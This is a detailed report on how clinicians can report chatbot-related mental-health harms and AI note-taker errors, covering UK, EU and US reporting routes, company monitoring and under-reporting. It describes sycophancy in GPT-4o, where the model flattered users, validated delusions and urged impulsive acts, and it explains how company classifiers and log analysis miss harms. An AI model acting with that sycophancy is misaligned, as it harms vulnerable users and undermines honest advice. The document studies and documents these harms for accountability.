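The closest American equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme is MedWatch, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices. Clinicians and patients can report to it voluntarily. It too covers only products that the agency regulates, which normally excludes chatbots sold without medical claims. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder.

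Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents". Cal OES describes the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The psychiatrist could fill in the form in a few minutes, but her patient's illness falls outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

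The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires the Office to review reports from developers but only allows it to review reports from the public. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Other clinicians are unlikely to learn much from the portal. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the incident reports through public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office will also produce its own report about the incidents it has received. If 50 psychiatrists used the portal to describe patients like hers, the Office would not have to read their submissions or mention them in that report.

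New York will soon have a similar channel. The governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The form will cover the same four items as California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline will get news of a catastrophe to the state sooner, but it doesn't help with this patient, because New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California.

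Another California law, SB 243, deals with companion chatbots and suicide but creates no channel for a clinician's report. As passed in 2025, it requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they won't have to report what happened to those users afterwards.

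The Federal Trade Commission takes complaints from anyone about almost any consumer product, including one from the woman whose son stopped his medication. It looks for patterns of unfair or deceptive business conduct and doesn't resolve individual complaints. It also isn't set up to ask a psychiatrist about her patient's sleep or medicines.

### Public collections

Anyone can send a case to the AI Incident Database, which already has an entry on a case much like this one. That entry, *Incident 1106*, covers chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions in several people, including Eugene Torres. It is based on four press articles, three of them from the technology site Futurism.

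The database normally requires a new incident to have a report published elsewhere, but it accepts "variants" without one. A variant is a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. If the psychiatrist's patient used one of the chatbots in that entry, she could submit his case without going to a journalist first.

This is probably the easiest route for her case, but the database can't make a company change its product or even respond to an entry. It also groups variants under the original incident, so someone counting incidents would miss her patient.

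The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects incidents automatically from news sources, so it would miss the case unless the press covered it. A man who became ill over six weeks and then recovered is not an obvious news story, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

The patient or his family could also fill in the Human Line Project's form. That might put them in touch with people who have had similar experiences, and his account could contribute to research like that of Morrin and colleagues. The group has no authority over AI companies either.

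### If the product is a hospital note-taker

Now suppose the psychiatrist's hospital uses AI software that listens to appointments and writes a summary for the record. A patient tells her that he has started taking lithium again, but the software records that he has stopped. She misses the mistake. A colleague relies on the summary and prescribes lithium. The patient takes it in addition to the lithium he already has and develops lithium poisoning.

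In England, she can report this through the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it strongly encourages reports of all suspected incidents with AI tools, including suspected inaccuracies (*MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*). It also advised GPs to use only tools registered as medical devices.

NHS England guidance quoted in the article suggests that note-taking software is probably a medical device if it uses generative AI to summarise the conversation, but probably not if it only turns speech into text that a qualified user can easily check. The tool that made the lithium error would therefore count, though a transcription tool that made the same mistake might not.

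The MHRA also advises organisations to notify the developer, which has a legal duty to report incidents to the agency. It is good practice for the hospital to report too, but the law does not require it. The MHRA, the developer or a medical specialist may then investigate, depending on how serious the problem is. The MHRA keeps a record even if nobody investigates. In Scotland, health professionals report device problems to a separate body, the Incident Reporting and Investigation Centre. In Northern Ireland, the EU's device rules apply.

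The MHRA's advice is less clear about small errors. It asked GPs to report every suspected inaccuracy, but its three criteria require an event that caused serious harm or might have done so. A misheard street name would fit the request but not the criteria. The lithium error would fit both even if a pharmacist had caught it in time, because the criteria include events that could cause serious harm if they happened again. One GP commented under the article that doctors don't report mistakes they correct in their own first drafts, and asked why AI should be different.

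By the time the article appeared, apparently in the summer of 2025, the MHRA had searched its Yellow Card database and found no reports about AI note-takers. The Royal College of GPs already knew that such tools could produce "inaccurate or fabricated details", so errors were probably occurring but going unreported.

In Dublin, the developer would have to report the poisoning under the EU's existing medical device rules if the note-taker counts as a device. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, and the high-risk rules for such products don't start until August 2028. Many existing products will be exempt even then, because under the EU's amendments, the rules apply to a type and model on sale before that date only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case,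 which could matter for public hospitals.

The AI Office's complaints tool probably wouldn't take the case either. The Office doesn't supervise AI in medical devices under these powers, and it generally doesn't supervise systems built on another company's model, as many note-takers are. If the psychiatrist thought the developer had broken the AI Act, she would have to complain to a national authority.

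In the United States, software that only helps to write and store records often falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting program, may not be much use. If the software is a device, the hospital must by law report deaths and serious injuries that the software may have caused.

American hospitals can also report errors to a patient safety organisation, and federal law lets them do so in confidence. If several of its member hospitals use the same AI note-taker, the organisation may notice a problem they share. It can warn its members, but it can't order the supplier to fix the software. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, recommended voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events, which leaves out details that could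 identify those involved.

A British social worker has fewer options. A tool that drafts child-protection notes is not a medical device, so the Yellow Card scheme doesn't cover a false warning of suicidal thoughts that the tool adds to a mother's file. The social worker can tell the council and the supplier about the error. If the mother finds out, she can use her data protection rights to ask the council to correct the record. Neither step reports it to a regulator that looks for the same fault elsewhere.

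### The routes compared

| Route | Who can report | Illness linked to a general-purpose chatbot | Harmful error by a note-taker | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card, UK | Patients, carers and professionals | No, unless the chatbot is a medical device | Yes, if the tool is a medical device | The MHRA keeps a record and may investigate |
| MedWatch, US | Patients and professionals; hospitals must report some device injuries | No, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot | Only if the tool is a medical device | The FDA keeps a record and may investigate |
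| Article 73, EU | Mainly developers | Usually no | If it is a device, only for breaches of rights, from August 2028 | The national authority must act within seven days |
| Developer, under the EU Code of Practice | Anyone | Yes, if the developer has signed | Possibly, if a signatory made the underlying model | The company decides whether to tell the AI Office |
| AI Office complaints tool, EU | Anyone | Only as an alleged breach of the AI Act | Usually no | The AI Office may investigate |
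| SB 53 portal, California | Developers and the public | No | No | The state may review a public report |
| RAISE Act channel, New York | Developers and the public, from January 2027 | No | No | Not yet open |
| Federal Trade Commission, US | Anyone | Yes, as a consumer complaint | Unlikely | Officials look for patterns and don't resolve single cases |
| Patient safety organisation, US | Member hospitals and their staff | Unlikely | Yes | It analyses the error in confidence |
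| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Yes, if published elsewhere or similar to a known case | Yes, on the same terms | The entry is public, but nobody has to act |

An English psychiatrist can report the lithium error to at least one regulator that wants such reports and has authority over the product, but no regulator in any of these places fills that role for the man harmed by the chatbot. The regulators that routinely assess individual injuries deal with medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission and the AI Incident Database would accept his case, but they don't judge whether the chatbot contributed to his illness. In the EU, the chatbot's developer may have to make that judgement.

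Professionals elsewhere may have even fewer places to send a report. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged AI-specific incident reporting.

A determined psychiatrist could send the case to several of these places anyway. But they don't share a case number or a common form, so someone who later combined their records might count her patient more than once. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even within the EU, developers' incident reports go to different authorities, none of which is required to combine them.

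## What can an AI company do with a professional's report?

The psychiatrist whose patient thought his employer was sending him coded messages could write to the chatbot's developer. The developer is the only organisation that can change the model, and it probably still has the man's conversations. How much it would learn from her letter depends on what its own monitoring has missed.

### How companies monitor their models

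Most monitoring is automatic, and Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of it. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen messages and replies during the conversation. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine whatever the first ones flagged. The company also periodically analyses stored logs in bulk to look for failures the classifiers missed.

When Claude.ai's classifier for suicide and self-harm flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with crisis helplines, according to Anthropic. The banner may help the user, but Anthropic doesn't learn from it what happened to them afterwards.

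Staff read some flagged conversations. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI's reviewers look at threats to harm other people and may pass extreme cases to the police. To protect the privacy of suicidal users, OpenAI doesn't automatically refer them to the police. Users can also rate replies with a thumbs up or down, which gives companies a great deal of feedback about which replies people liked.

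A classifier finds only the kind of problem that somebody built it to find. Bulk analysis of logs can reveal patterns nobody expected, which is why Anthropic developed Clio, a tool now called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one. The tool groups similar answers, and staff see a description of each group instead of the conversations.

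This method has its own weaknesses, which Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes. To protect privacy, the tool drops any group with too few conversations or users, so a new and rare harm could be missing from the results. The tool can also overstate how often problems occur, because if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong.

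Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies can't rely on automatic detection alone. They cite *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors detected the rest.

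This is weaker support for clinicians' reports than it first appears. The people reporting incidents were Microsoft's engineers and customers, and most of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely were slow services or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a model. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so their monitors were immature. But users often found the bad outputs, and people raised fewer false alarms than monitors did (6.6% compared with 11.0%). People's reports took longer to resolve, partly because they more often went to the wrong team first. A psychiatrist's letter could easily go to the wrong team too.

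### How many users show signs of a crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. Platformer noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the numbers in the last column are based on that figure.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
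| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and then estimated how often real conversations matched them.

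Rare problems are hard to measure this way. Suppose that 100 out of every million messages really show signs of psychosis or mania, which would match OpenAI's 0.01%. A detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags just one in 1,000 of the other messages. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only 90 of its 1,090 flags are correct:

90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

A company that counted only the flags would report a rate of 0.11%, about 11 times too high. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially. But it didn't publish its detector's error rates, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

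The estimates also describe only what people typed. They don't show how many of these users were ill, whether ChatGPT made them worse, or what happened to them next.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the figures. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* still used them to estimate that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users, and the model had changed several times.

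Anthropic, Google and Character.AI don't appear to have published comparable estimates. Anthropic's studies, including the one by Sharma and colleagues, count conversations instead of people. An earlier Anthropic study of emotional support found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. That figure doesn't measure how many people were in danger.

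### What a professional can add

The psychiatrist knows that her patient spent 12 days in hospital, that he had no history of mental illness, and that he recovered. The chat log may contain none of this. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write much the same thing even though one is agitated and certain and the other is calm and open to doubt. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

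They also point out that people can deteriorate even if the chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe. Someone may stop sleeping or seeing friends because they are always talking to it. The company could see messages arriving at 4 a.m., but it couldn't tell whether the person was in trouble or just worked night shifts.

Professionals can also report harms that no classifier covers. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide had apparently asked about diet, which a suicide classifier isn't designed to flag. Once a company knows about the case, it can easily check whether its current model still suggests bromide.

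Sometimes the company has important information that the professional doesn't. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her therapist couldn't have warned OpenAI about conversations Rottenberg had never mentioned.

### Sending the report

To investigate, the company needs the conversation or a link to it, the model version or exact dates, and the patient's consent (a later section covers the privacy of transcripts). A short clinical account should cover what happened before, during and after the period of heavy use. Without the conversation, the psychiatrist would have to name her patient so that the company could search for that person among hundreds of millions of users.

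A clinician can report a patient's conversation to OpenAI without signing in if the patient creates a shared link to it (OpenAI, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*). A second form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, asks for links where available, but it is for policy violations and illegal content. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion for six weeks doesn't fit either category well, and neither form seems designed for a medical history.

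OpenAI also runs a program that pays people to find safety flaws. Outside the program's main categories, OpenAI may reward reports of flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A psychiatrist can show that her patient was harmed, but she is unlikely to know how to fix the model.

Anthropic invites feedback about sensitive conversations at an email address for user safety. Its suicide and self-harm protocol mentions procedures for concerns that arrive through "user reports or third-party referrals". These should cover a letter from a clinician, but the protocol describes no separate route for professionals.

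Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found explicit reporting channels at six: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They found none in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Cohere and Magic, though these companies may still accept reports, since a framework doesn't cover everything a company does. The existing channels are mostly for users and security researchers, and no large AI company seems to have a form designed for clinicians, teachers or social workers.

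A working form doesn't guarantee an answer either. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an account registered to a 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies. They received one response in two weeks, and it didn't identify the report it was answering, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Staff may have read the other 19 without replying, and OpenAI may have improved the process since. But a psychiatrist who heard nothing back probably wouldn't write again.

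### Clinicians as advisers

AI companies work with many clinicians, mostly as advisers and evaluators. OpenAI's Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in October 2025. More than 170 of them had recently helped with its mental health research by writing model answers, rating replies or commenting on its approach. More than 80 mental health experts helped develop the test described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced a partnership between the two organizations. Anthropic takes advice from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which brings together clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

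This work is useful, but an adviser who rates 50 replies is answering the company's question about conversations the company chose, while the psychiatrist who reports a patient in hospital is raising a problem the company may not have thought to ask about. Advisers may know of such cases from their own clinics, and some probably mention them, but whether the company hears about a case this way depends on who is in its network.

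A company also can't expect one psychiatrist's report to settle what its chatbot should have written. When OpenAI asked clinicians to read replies and judge whether they were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### From a report to a changed model

Suppose the psychiatrist's letter reaches the right team, with the transcript attached. The team would first find out which model the man used and whether it had access to earlier chats. Then they would try to reproduce the failure by giving the same messages to the same model many times, because a chatbot's answers to the same message can vary. If the company has retired that model, they can test only its successors.

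Anthropic addresses this last problem with a method called prefilling. Researchers take a real conversation that went badly with an older model and ask a newer one to continue from the middle. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes changing course harder for it. Users shared these conversations through Claude's feedback button, so this is a documented case of user reports being turned into a test.

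In results from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of such conversations about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. But Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time in a separate set of conversations where Claude may have been too agreeable, so a model can improve a lot on one harm and still do badly on another.

Engineers next need to turn the one failure into a general test. If they train the model only on the transcript about the employer, it may learn to handle coded messages from employers and still agree that the neighbours are transmitting thoughts. They need many variations, with different beliefs and levels of certainty. Some should describe real workplace problems, so that the model doesn't treat every complaint about an employer as a delusion. They also have to keep some examples out of training, because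 a model can do well on familiar test questions without improving in general.

The test must also be long enough. Morrin and colleagues note that many tests use about five exchanges, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds over days or weeks. A chatbot might challenge the man's belief on the first evening and accept it by the fourth week. Morrin and colleagues recommend scoring every exchange, rather than only the last reply, to show when the chatbot began to give way.

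Meanwhile, analysts can search the logs for similar conversations. This could show whether the psychiatrist's patient was one of five or one of 50,000, which the psychiatrist can't find out herself.

The company then has to choose a remedy. It can change the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), send risky conversations to a different model, remind users to take breaks, or retrain the model. Retraining usually takes longest but may change the model's behavior most thoroughly. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI combined retraining with several of the quicker measures.

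Finally, the company tests the new model. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies, a much smaller improvement. The two results don't contradict each other because they have different baselines, but publishing only the first would make the problem look closer to solved.

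All these steps are feasible, and companies have carried out most of them. But no company seems to have published a case in which an outside professional's report led to a specific change in a model.

If the faulty product is a hospital's note-taker, the supplier must first find out where the error arose. The software may have mistranscribed the word "restarted", or the language model may have wrongly summarised a correct transcript. Chen and colleagues warn that unexpected output can come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, a bug or misuse. The hospital can help by keeping the audio, transcript and draft note.

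### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

The best-documented example of a company correcting a chatbot's behaviour is from April 2025. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, markedly sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of its expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

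The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users, AI experts and former technology executives complained publicly, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot had supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

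OpenAI's account of who noticed the flattery doesn't mention clinicians, and they could hardly have noticed it sooner than users did. Anyone could spot it within a few messages, but a patient who became deluded that weekend might not have seen a psychiatrist until the update was gone. A company doesn't need doctors' reports to detect a sudden change that is obvious to ordinary users.

But the episode also shows why user feedback can fail. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. People tend to like being agreed with. A man who believes he has discovered a secret code will presumably give a thumbs up to a chatbot that confirms it, though his psychiatrist would give it a thumbs down. The man's rating then counts as evidence that the chatbot is working well.

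OpenAI removed the flattering update in days but took about six months to announce routine tests for harms that build up gradually. In May 2025 it said that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. In October it announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to its standard safety tests. Clinicians' reports might have helped in those months, though many of the clinicians who had seen cases hadn't yet published them.

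### Matching chat logs with patients' records

The planned UCSF and Stanford study of chat logs and treatment records would combine what companies and clinicians each know. Sarma told López González that he hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis. Companies could use these markers to decide when to restrict a user's access or, if the user is a child, alert the parents.

Even good markers would need careful testing before a company used them on everyone. Suppose a marker appears in 80% of people in crisis and 2% of everyone else. In a clinic where half the patients are in crisis, nearly everyone with the marker is in crisis. Among a million ordinary users, 700 of them in crisis, the marker would flag 560 of those people and about 20,000 others. A company might reasonably show everyone flagged a gentle suggestion to take a break, but cutting them all off or alerting 20,000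 families would do harm.

Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians send brief reports of suspected cases, that patients be able to donate their transcripts, and that researchers link both to later events such as hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The linked records would show what happened to patients after different kinds of conversation, which neither companies nor clinics can currently show well.

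Companies have so far given outsiders more limited access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose their own questions and were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But they saw only grouped results, and the privacy rules are meant to stop anyone from linking a conversation to a person. These limits protect users, but they also prevented the researchers from learning whether any user later became ill.

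### Should professionals report directly to companies?

The arguments for reporting directly to the company are speed and access. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the same day it recognised the problem, whereas a regulator would first have had to ask the company for information. The company can also identify the exact model, test a fix, and search for other affected users. For a harm with a simple remedy, such as dangerous advice about bromide, a direct report is probably the quickest way to protect other users.

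The main objection is that the company would be judging its own product. It may be facing lawsuits over similar injuries, and it knows that a safer chatbot can be less popular. Anthropic found that one of its models, Haiku 4.5, was better at correcting course because training had encouraged it to push back, but that users could find the pushback excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks that explains the model's low score. The change may have been right for most users, but someone with a growing delusion might have been safer with Haiku 4.5. A company that depends on users' goodwill isn't well placed to make that choice alone.

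Reports sent directly to a developer also leave no public record. If 50 psychiatrists wrote to the same developer about similar patients, none would know about the other 49. A rival company whose model had the same fault wouldn't hear about it, and researchers couldn't check whether the developer had acted. Companies publish percentages and test scores when they choose to, but they don't publish a list of the reports they receive.

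The psychiatrist can avoid some of these problems by sending the case both to the developer and to somewhere independent, such as the AI Incident Database, if her patient agrees. She should keep a dated copy of her report to the developer. If similar cases come to light a year later, her copy may be the only evidence outside the company of when it first heard about the problem.

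## Why do most harms go unreported, and what raises reporting?

Most doctors don't report harm even from medicines, although British doctors have had a form and a regulator for that purpose since 1964. A psychiatrist who reports a patient's chatbot-related illness is therefore doing something unusual.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

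Doctors don't reliably report serious drug reactions more often than other drug reactions. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel off. Canada had 674 cases in six years, but the national programme received reports of only 4% of them. An Australian hospital did far better, with reports for 72% of 81 patients who had severe skin reactions.

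Because underreporting rates vary so much, a regulator can't calculate the true number of cases from the number of reports it receives. The true number is about 6 times the reported number if 82% of cases go unreported, and 50 times if 98% do.

### The "seven deadly sins"

In 1976 William Inman, a British specialist in drug safety, listed the reasons doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions. People call them the "seven deadly sins", though later versions of the list have more than seven. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) looked for these reasons, and others added later, in 65 studies of health professionals. The table shows eight of the reasons, and its last column averages only the studies that found each one.

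| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, how or where | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lacking time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fearing to look foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
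| No form | Not having a form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after a report | 9% | 29% |

The reasons rank differently in the two columns. A lack of feedback came up in only six studies, perhaps because researchers rarely asked about it, but it mattered to nearly three in ten respondents in those six. Fear of being sued (covered in a later section) appeared in 29% of the studies. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009.

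Professionals gave these reasons for their own behaviour, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, who may well report least. Watching clinicians at work gives a slightly different picture. *Why Clinicians Don’t Report Adverse Drug Events*, an observational study in Canadian hospitals, found no pharmacist or physician reporting to an outside agency. But staff regularly wrote drug harms in patients' notes so that colleagues would know. The official forms had about 35 fields, largely for information already in the notes, so reporting would have meant writing much of it again.

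Some professionals don't report harms because they never notice them. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 55 of the 132 professionals surveyed had never reported an adverse drug reaction, and 78% of them said they would have done so if they had ever suspected one. Some of them had probably seen reactions without recognising them.

### What the MHRA's research found

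The closest study to AI harms, published in November 2025 by the research firm Woodnewton for the MHRA, asked why people don't report harm from digital mental health tools. These tools include mood trackers, therapy apps and some products that use AI. The study wasn't about general-purpose chatbots, though several participants brought up ChatGPT.

Woodnewton spoke to 200 people. It held 24 focus groups with 131 adults, 93 of whom had a diagnosed mental health condition, and six groups with 39 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It also interviewed 30 professionals, including ten social workers, three GPs, three mental health nurses, three school safeguarding practitioners and a psychiatrist. A study like this can explain why people stay silent but can't measure how many do.

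To report a harm, a person has to understand that the product could cause harm, recognise that it has done so, know where to report it, and feel motivated to report it. Woodnewton found obstacles at each of these steps.

Most of the adults Woodnewton questioned thought mental health apps had little effect, good or bad. If one made them feel worse, they would delete it. When asked to imagine that a fitness app's bad advice had seriously injured their back, many said they would assume it was their own fault. One participant didn't feel entitled to complain about anything free.

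Users also thought they would struggle to recognise harm in themselves, because their moods already varied with work and relationships and many were having other treatment at the same time. They expected health professionals to be better at spotting it, but most of the professionals had barely considered the possibility. "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems," said one GP. A mental health nurse expected anyone distressed by an app to stop using it.

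Some participants worried that AI could amplify a user's negative beliefs and feed them back. They pointed out that a user in this loop would be unlikely to notice it, and so unlikely to report it.

No participant thought of the Yellow Card scheme without prompting, though most of the health professionals knew of it from its use for medicines. Most of the other professionals had never heard of it. The study is inconsistent about how much this matters. Its summary lists not knowing how to report among the main reasons people don't report, but participants also said they could easily find out if they wanted to. That may be harder in a crisis, as one participant said that raising a concern would be hard "if you were in a bad place".

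Motivation to report was also weak. A Yellow Card report brings the sender no treatment or compensation, and Woodnewton compares reporting to giving blood. Professionals would mostly tell a colleague or manager, which might stop one team from recommending the app but would warn nobody else. A psychological wellbeing practitioner felt a moral duty to contact the company but doubted there would be time.

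Users said they would probably tell a professional who had recommended the app, if they were seeing that person anyway. This helps little with general-purpose chatbots, which people mostly find for themselves. The teenagers were most likely to tell a teacher or another trusted adult, and only about something very serious. They were extremely unlikely to report problems through a separate website.

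Woodnewton concluded that reporting should be built into the apps. Apps should give users a short, plain account of the risks when they sign up, then ask from time to time how things are going, accept praise as well as complaints, and direct anyone with a very bad experience to the Yellow Card scheme. They could also monitor for worrying patterns of use. Professionals wanted authoritative guidance on which products to recommend and where to send concerns, and some wanted alerts about new risks.

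Regular check-ins with users would work well for detecting anxiety caused by an app. Like thumbs-up ratings, they would work badly for detecting AI-associated delusions, because the user may be delighted with the chatbot and somebody else has to notice the illness.

### Chatbot use that nobody mentions

A professional can notice a harm from a chatbot only if the chatbot comes up. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

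*The Parallel Consultation* notes that the survey had no question specifically about telling a doctor. But 63% had told nobody, so at least that share had not told a doctor. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the others may have told only a friend or parent.

Many of these young people had access to a doctor, and their odds of having discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months were nearly twice those of other young people. Most also had no complaint, because 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that these ratings may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice.

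This is consistent with the American Psychological Association's finding that 77% of psychologists had patients who discussed their AI use, since a psychologist with only one such patient counts toward the 77%.

Professionals could ask patients about their AI use, but *The Parallel Consultation* finds that this is not yet a standard question when a patient first arrives. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) describes a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* that urges clinicians to ask about it as they ask about sleep, diet and alcohol. Shaddy Saba of New York University says the question shouldn't imply that using AI is good or bad. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a similar approach, in which the clinician asks what the patient gets out of the chatbot before raising any concerns, and invites the patient to bring in some of the conversations.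 Having those conversations would also help supply the transcript that a good report needs.

Follow-up questions matter as well. When the Danish man with grandiose delusions mentioned ChatGPT, hospital staff didn't ask more about it.

A professional who does ask, and suspects harm, still has to work out whether the product is reportable. This is becoming clearer for some products. MHRA's *Regulating and Evaluating Digital Mental Health Technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) announced that the agency's guidance for manufacturers now includes AI therapy chatbots among its examples of incidents, but that doesn't bring general-purpose chatbots into the Yellow Card scheme. Diffidence and insecurity, two of the reasons professionals give for not reporting drug reactions, are probably stronger here too, because doctors know that drugs can cause rashes but may not know whether a chatbot can cause the harm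 they suspect.

### How many reports should we expect?

An invented example shows how these losses combine. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 people. Of these, 40% see a professional, who asks 25% of them about AI. Everyone who is asked answers honestly, and the professional recognises the harm. Professionals then report 6% of the cases they recognise, a figure borrowed from Hazell and Shakir's median. The expected number of reports is

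100 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.6

If each of 100 cases independently has a 0.6% chance of being reported, the chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At that rate, the chatbot would have to harm 500 people before a regulator could expect three reports.

The next table shows what happens when one or more of the steps improve.

| Change | See a professional | Asked about AI | Reported | Expected reports |
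|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Every harmed person sees a professional | 100% | 25% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Professionals ask everyone | 40% | 100% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Professionals report four times as often | 40% | 25% | 24% | 2.4 |
| Professionals ask everyone and report four times as often | 40% | 100% | 24% | 9.6 |

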